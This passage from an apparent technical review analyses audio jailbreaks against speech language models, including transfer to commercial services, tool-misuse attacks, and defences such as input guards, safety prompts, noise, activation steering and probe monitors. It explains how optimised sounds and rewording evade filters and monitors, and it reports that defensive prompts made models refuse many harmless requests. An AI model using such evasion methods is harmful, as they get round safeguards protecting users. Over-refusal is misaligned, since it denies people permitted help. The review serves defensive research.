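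As in the surrogate experiment with text jailbreaks, the researchers started with attacks that had already worked, so the mean success rate of 72 per cent on Voxtral Mini is a fall from 100 per cent, even though they had a local copy of a model with the same name. The commercial service used a different format for describing tools, which may have made tool misuse harder, but this would not explain why some attacks failed to make the model pass on a link or give false information. The hosted model may also differ from the local copy in ways the researchers could not see.

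Voxtral Small, the more informative case, shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different and much larger language model. The drop in success rate from 72 to 45 per cent suggests that the recordings were fitted to the language model as well as the encoder. Attacks meant to produce a refusal transferred best, perhaps because a refusal can be worded in many ways. Only 14 per cent of the attacks meant to produce a link, which has to be exact, still worked.

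Of the three commercial services attacked, two run versions of the models the researchers used to prepare the recordings, and the third runs a closely related model. The figures therefore don't support Rzeczpospolita's report that the attack transfers without trouble to closed commercial systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe transfer between models as insufficient, especially between different model families. Futurism reported more carefully that the attackers needed the full weights of the model they targeted.

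That requirement gives little protection to services built on open models. The open model gives attackers a near-exact surrogate on which they can prepare recordings without querying the service. Attacks caused tool misuse in most trials on each of two models, Microsoft's model and Voxtral Mini, even though the service's own settings were secret.

Chen, Wang and colleagues disclosed the attack to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, according to Futurism. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that applications usually surround a model with other software, and that Microsoft offers developers tools to add further protection.

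Microsoft's description of the tests is accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they tested standalone models and simple voice agents, not integrated platforms or devices. An application could, for example, require confirmation before sending each email, as Voxtral Mini often did unprompted. But Microsoft's published reply includes no test results for an application with such protections, so it doesn't show how much they would help. The reply also leaves protection to each developer who uses the model.

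### Evidence from closed models

GPT-4o's audio model is the only closed-weight model in these transfer experiments. Spoken persuasion prompts transferred well to it from the surrogate, but sounds optimised to draw out harmful content did not. It is still exposed to other audio-originated attacks, because an attacker can search for effective edits by querying it directly, as BoN does.

These results are also becoming dated. Microsoft and Mistral introduced Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral in 2025, and none of the experiments tested the voice assistants on sale in late 2026. Most of the experiments also sent files through a programming interface, which bypasses whatever an app adds around the model. Shen and colleagues' 2024 test of the ChatGPT app is an exception.

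Transfer tests also underestimate what an attacker with the weights could do. AudioHijack succeeded on nearly all the open models when the researchers could compute gradients, but much less often on Voxtral Small when they couldn't. Outside researchers can't compute gradients on a closed model, so if an attack fails to transfer, they can't tell whether the model resists optimised sound or their surrogate was too different from it. Only the developer, or a tester the developer gives access to, can find out by running the white-box attack.

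## Trials of defences against both families

Defence trials give some indication of what each attack exploits. A text filter should catch only jailbreaks that work through their words, and cleaning up the sound should affect only those that work through the waveform. The results only partly match these predictions. In one study, a written safety instruction stopped altered voices more reliably than it stopped conventional jailbreaks read aloud.

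### General-purpose defences in JALMBench

Peng and colleagues knew of no defence specific to audio jailbreaks, so they tried five general ones. Some add a safety instruction to the prompt, and the others check the model's finished answer. The table shows the effect of one of each kind, the AdaShield prompt and the LLaMA-Guard safety classifier. The paper's summary table has mislabelled columns, but they do not affect the averages shown here.

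| Defence | Text-transferred mean | Audio-originated mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA-Guard on the answer | 29.5% | 50.7% |
| AdaShield prompt | 25.7% | 48.7% |

Dangerous instructions read much the same whether persuasion or an edited recording produced them, so a filter on the model's answers should reduce the success of both attack families by a similar proportion. LLaMA-Guard, a filter of this kind, reduced the success of text-transferred attacks by 33 per cent and of audio-originated attacks by 29 per cent. AdaShield reduced them by 42 and 32 per cent respectively. Neither defence changed which family succeeded more often.

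About two-thirds of the successes got past a filter designed to recognise unsafe text, possibly because LLaMA-Guard and the GPT-4o judge differ on which answers count as unsafe. Repeated attempts may also contribute, since an attack with many tries succeeds if the filter misses just one unsafe answer. If a filter has an independent 70 per cent chance of catching each unsafe answer, an attack that produces five of them gets at least one through 83 per cent of the time.

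The most effective defence doubled the number of attempts attackers needed. This is a modest obstacle for someone uploading files, but a larger one for someone who has to play each recording aloud.

JALMBench counts black-box AdvWave as audio-originated, although it is a rewording attack. It was also the attack best able to adapt to a defence. The 48.7 per cent that remained under AdaShield is therefore a poor measure of how well a safety prompt handles altered sound.

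A filter on the answer leaves everything it doesn't flag unchanged, so it reduces usefulness only through the delay it adds and any harmless answers it withholds. A safety prompt, however, precedes every request and can make the model less accurate or more hesitant on any of them.

### What an input guard catches

Feng and colleagues tested two defences on their ten open models. The first, VoiceShield, is a classifier built on the Whisper speech recogniser that checks each recording before the model receives it. If VoiceShield flags a recording, the system returns a fixed refusal. The second is a prompt that tells the model to refuse operational help with harmful acts but to answer harmless questions normally, including those on sensitive topics.

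The attacks did not adapt to either defence, because the researchers chose the wording, voices and edits without using the models' answers. The table gives the average success rates, with the benign refusal rate in the last row.

| Request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Conventional jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
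| Buried request | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Acoustic variation, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal edits, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the conventional jailbreaks, but it reduced the success of plain harmful requests by only 38 per cent. When the researchers buried an explicit harmful request among harmless tasks, the reduction was 8 per cent. The harmful meaning was explicit in all three cases, so the guard seems to have learned to recognise the language of a jailbreak, such as open attempts to override the model's rules, more than the harm in the request.

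A rough count supports this. The plain requests comprised 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. With VoiceShield in place, all ten models refused 87 of the 200, and the guard had blocked 40 of those 87 (46 per cent). Voxtral Small refused only 14 harmless requests with the guard on, so at most about 14 of the 40 were harmless. That leaves roughly 26 blocked requests out of the 100 harmful ones.

VoiceShield did no better against buried requests than blocking recordings at random. With it in place, users lost about 16 per cent of the harmless answers they would otherwise have received. Random blocking at that rate would have lowered the success rate of buried requests to 13.8 per cent, slightly below the 15.2 per cent achieved with VoiceShield.

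The figures support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the guard is brittle to acoustic search, but they don't show that an unusual voice fools it. Of the 2,000 recordings in the acoustic search, 1,717 were in languages other than English, so the guard may have missed many of them because of the language. The signal edits all kept the English wording, and VoiceShield reduced their success by 15 per cent.

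The 20 tries would also have helped attacks get past a guard that handled every voice equally well. If such a guard blocked a quarter of recordings at random, an attack with one working variant would still get through 75 per cent of the time, and one with three would get through 98 per cent of the time. To separate these explanations, the researchers could report how often the guard flags a single recording in each language and voice.

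Differences of one or two percentage points in these results mean little. Acoustic variation succeeded on 66 per cent of requests to Voxtral Small without the guard and 67 per cent with it. The guard only blocks recordings, so it cannot make an attack work better, and something else in the test must have varied between runs.

### A safety instruction against altered voices

Although the defensive prompt contains only words, it worked best against attacks that alter the sound. It reduced the success of signal edits by 90 per cent and that of acoustic variation by 79 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for conventional jailbreaks and 44 per cent for buried requests.

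This suggests that the models had understood the altered recordings, because a model that could not make out the request could not have applied the instruction to it. Changing the voice or the waveform apparently made the models less likely to refuse a request they recognised, and a reminder reversed much of that effect. The rewording attacks, unlike altered recordings of plain requests, also contain material designed to counter such a reminder.

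The contrast is clearest in Voxtral Small. Adding the prompt cut the success rate of acoustic variation from 66 to 5 per cent and that of signal edits from 40 to 2 per cent. The rate for conventional jailbreaks fell only from 74 to 28 per cent, and the rate for buried requests rose from 39 to 50 per cent.

The position of the instruction may matter. Eight of the models received it as a system prompt, but the two Voxtral models don't support one, so it went at the start of the user's message. A jailbreak in the same message may override it more easily. With the instruction in place, 73 conventional jailbreaks still succeeded, 59 of them on the Voxtral models. On the other eight models, the instruction cut successes from 56 to 14 out of 800. The Voxtral models were also the easiest to jailbreak with conventional attacks when there was no defence, so the instruction's position is only a possible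 cause.

The choice of defence changes which family looks more dangerous in this study. The table gives unweighted means over the three rewording attacks and the two audio attacks.

| Defence | Rewording attacks | Audio attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 34.1% |
| VoiceShield | 10.6% | 31.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 8.8% | 6.0% |

Rewording has only a small lead under the defensive prompt, and AdaShield produced no such reversal in JALMBench. That benchmark gave BoN 600 tries instead of 20, and its audio attacks included AdvWave, which rewrites repeatedly. The extra tries and the repeated rewriting would make these two attacks harder to stop with a prompt.

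### The cost in refused requests

Much of the defensive prompt's protection came from making the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The share of harmless requests they answered fell from 82.9 to 53.9 per cent, a loss of about a third. The prompt reduced attack success by a larger proportion, so it was selective, but attack success rates alone make it look better than it was.

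The increase in refusals of benign requests varied greatly between models. The benign refusal rate rose from 1 to 51 per cent on Voxtral Small and from 6 to 53 per cent on Audio Flamingo 3, where the average success rate over plain requests and all five attacks fell from 26 to 1 per cent. The trade-off was much better on MiDashengLM. Its benign refusal rate rose from 5 to 14 per cent, while the success rate of role-play fell from 52 to 15 per cent and that of acoustic variation from 60 to 23 per cent. A developer therefore could not choose a prompt based on averages over other models.

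Of the 200 plain requests, the number that all ten models answered fell from 23 with no defence to 14 with VoiceShield and 2 with the defensive prompt.

These harmless requests are harder than everyday ones because they can mention drugs, fraud or violence, as in a request for a story about a character who uses heroin. Models would presumably refuse far fewer everyday requests, such as questions about the weather. But they refused nearly half of these harmless requests even though the prompt explicitly instructed them to answer educational and fictional requests on such topics. The benign refusal rate also does not measure any decline in the quality of the answers the models did give.

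Delay was a minor drawback by comparison. VoiceShield took 0.14 seconds to check a recording. It shortened the average time from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds for requests that every model refused, because the model never had to process the blocked ones. The average rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds for requests that every model answered.

### Noise and changes to the recording

Feng and colleagues test only VoiceShield and the prompt, but they also review defences designed for audio. The simplest adds random noise to the recording before the model receives it. Peri and colleagues and Su and colleagues both use it to disrupt an attacker's optimised perturbations.

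The reason it might work is less obvious than it seems. If an attacker changes each of n samples by a small amount e in the direction that favours the wanted answer, the total effect is again n × e × c, where c is the effect of a unit change. Random noise of typical size s pushes in both directions, so most of its effects cancel, leaving a total of about

√n × s × c.

To match the attack, s would have to be √n times as large as e, or about 179 times for a two-second recording with 32,000 samples. Noise that strong could drown out the speech. So if weak noise stops a perturbation, the perturbation probably either depends on an exact pattern or is barely strong enough to make the model comply.

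An attacker who knows that the defence adds random noise can optimise the perturbation to work on average over many samples of that noise, much as Chen, Song and colleagues optimised AudioJailbreak over many room echoes. Testing the defence only on recordings made before it existed would not reveal this weakness. Noise should also do little against spoken persuasion unless it obscures the words.

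Added noise could even help an attacker, as machine noise did on SALMONN-13B in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Feng and colleagues include several kinds of noise among their signal edits. A developer would need to check the effect of added noise on refusals of plain requests as well as on optimised sounds.

In ALMGuard, Jin and colleagues add their own perturbation to selected frequency bands instead of trying to remove the attacker's changes. They choose it to activate the model's safety features while leaving the meaning almost intact. Like an attacker's perturbation, it may not work on a model other than the one it was fitted to.

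### Changes inside the model

Other defences leave the recording alone and alter the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a request. In activation steering, the developer adds a fixed vector to the internal state h:

h′ = h + αv.

The vector v points from states that lead to harmful answers towards states that lead to refusals, and α sets how strongly v is applied. SARSteer derives v by comparing a model's activations on harmful prompts with its activations when the input also contains refusal text. ARGUS trains a classifier and uses the direction that separates its two classes as v.

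Steering does not depend on recognising a particular sound, so it could help against both families. But spoken persuasion may move the model's internal state too far for a given α to correct. A larger α would make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests too, unless the developer found a direction that affected only harmful ones. The defensive prompt involves the same trade-off, but developers adjust its wording rather than a number.

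Activation patching is more selective. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add imperceptible noise to speech, and some of these attacks succeeded every time. Their defence finds the neurons most sensitive to the attack, then replaces those neurons' activations or sets them to zero as the model runs, without retraining. They report that it improved robustness by up to 99 per cent with negligible loss of usefulness.

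That result is a best case, and it concerns optimised noise, an audio-originated attack. If suppressing a limited set of neurons can undo the attack without harming ordinary answers, the noise probably acts through features that the model doesn't need in order to understand the request. Persuasion, however, works only if the model understands it, and the neurons that respond to a persuasive argument may also be necessary for following harmless ones. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same defence to work as well against persuasion.

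An attacker with the model's weights could try to get around the patch by computing a new perturbation on the patched model. The new perturbation might use different neurons, so a patch that stops the original perturbations may not stop it. This would be harder against a closed service, where the attacker could see neither the weights nor the patch.

### Audio-aware guards and safety training

SALMONN-Guard addresses a different weakness, which is that a filter that checks only the typed instruction, or only part of the audio, could miss an attack that combines them. Yang and colleagues, who devised the staged conversation between two synthetic speakers, fine-tuned a multimodal model to examine the audio and typed text together. It filters harmful combinations and generates prompts that encourage the main model to refuse.

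The team that designed the attack also built the guard, so the guard needs testing on combinations that the team did not construct. Such a guard should also be able to detect a spoken persuasion jailbreak, because the recording contains all of the jailbreak's content, but only if the guard has been trained to identify the request within the argument. VoiceShield's results on buried requests show how easily a guard can fail to do this.

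Safety training changes the model itself. Alexos and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. In general form, it chooses the model's weights θ to

minimise over θ the average of max L(M(a + δ), refusal), with the maximum taken over perturbations δ no larger than ε.

Here a is a spoken harmful request, M is the model and L is small when the model refuses. The inner step searches for the perturbation that makes refusal least likely. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that perturbation. Training therefore includes an attacker that adapts to the model, at least for perturbations up to size ε.

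Feng and colleagues write that this method made a system joining a speech encoder to the text model FLAN-T5 safer than standard training did. The attacks were optimised perturbations, so the evidence again concerns the audio-originated family. The waveform of a spoken role-play differs from that of a plain request by more than any reasonable value of ε would allow, so a developer would have to add spoken role-plays and persuasive requests to the training data separately.

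Retraining is expensive and needs many spoken examples. SEA needs fewer recordings because it generates artificial embeddings to stand in for malicious audio. The Yang group that introduced SSJ has worked on reshaping a model's internal states to make it safer without making it refuse too many harmless requests. Feng and colleagues did not apply steering, patching or any trained defence to their ten models, so no common test ranks these methods against VoiceShield or a simple prompt.

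### Carrying text defences over to speech

The most direct way to reuse a text defence is to transcribe the recording and filter the transcript. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but a transcription check they ran for another purpose suggests how well it would work. On a sample of 160 recordings with signal edits, Whisper's average word error rate was 1.9 per cent, or roughly one wrong word in every four requests of about 14 words each.

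A text filter would therefore receive almost the same words with or without the edits, so the edits would help the attacker very little. The filter would still have to recognise the plain request as harmful. A spoken persuasion jailbreak would reach it as a nearly exact copy of the typed one and would be just as likely to get past it. If a request were split between speech and typing, the filter would need both parts. Transcription would also add delay and discard tone of voice.

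*The Alignment Curse* tests a monitor that uses a model's internal states instead of a transcript. If spoken and typed requests produce similar states, a monitor trained to recognise harmful text should also recognise harmful speech. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the states that typed prompts produced in the middle layers of four omni-models. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training moderation tools. The probes were either linear, which compute a weighted sum of the activations, or MLPs, which are small neural networks that can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

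The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed harmful prompts against false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful prompts correctly flagged, FP the number of harmless ones flagged and FN the number of harmful ones missed. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Model | Linear, text | Linear, speech | MLP, text | MLP, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
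| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| InteractiveOmni | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The probes lost least on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and most on InteractiveOmni, whose internal states for speech and text are furthest apart, as the paper's theory would suggest. The probability that a monitor flags a prompt depends on the internal state, just as the probability of an unsafe answer does. The same bound therefore applies, and the flagging rate can differ between text and speech by at most √(d/2) when the divergence is d.

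The lower scores may be worse than those from a monitor that simply flagged every prompt. Such a monitor would score 2h/(1 + h), where h is the harmful share of the prompts. If half the prompts were harmful, it would score 0.67, higher than the linear probe's score for speech on either Qwen2.5-Omni-3B or InteractiveOmni.

Jailbreaks also seem to carry over to speech better than the monitors do. On Qwen3-Omni, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo kept nearly all of their typed scores when spoken, but the MLP probe fell from 0.86 to 0.73. These measures use different scales and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The probe may do worse because speech shifts all its scores by a similar amount. A threshold set on text would then be wrong for speech, even though harmful prompts would still score higher than harmless ones. Resetting the threshold on labelled recordings could correct that. If harmful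 and harmless scores instead overlap more in speech, developers would have to train the probe on speech.

The experiment measures only detection. The probes were not connected to a system that blocks requests, so there is no attack success rate under the defence, and no attacker tried to evade the monitor. A probe that flags ordinary harmful speech might still miss a persuasive request, or a sound optimised to mislead both the model and the probe.
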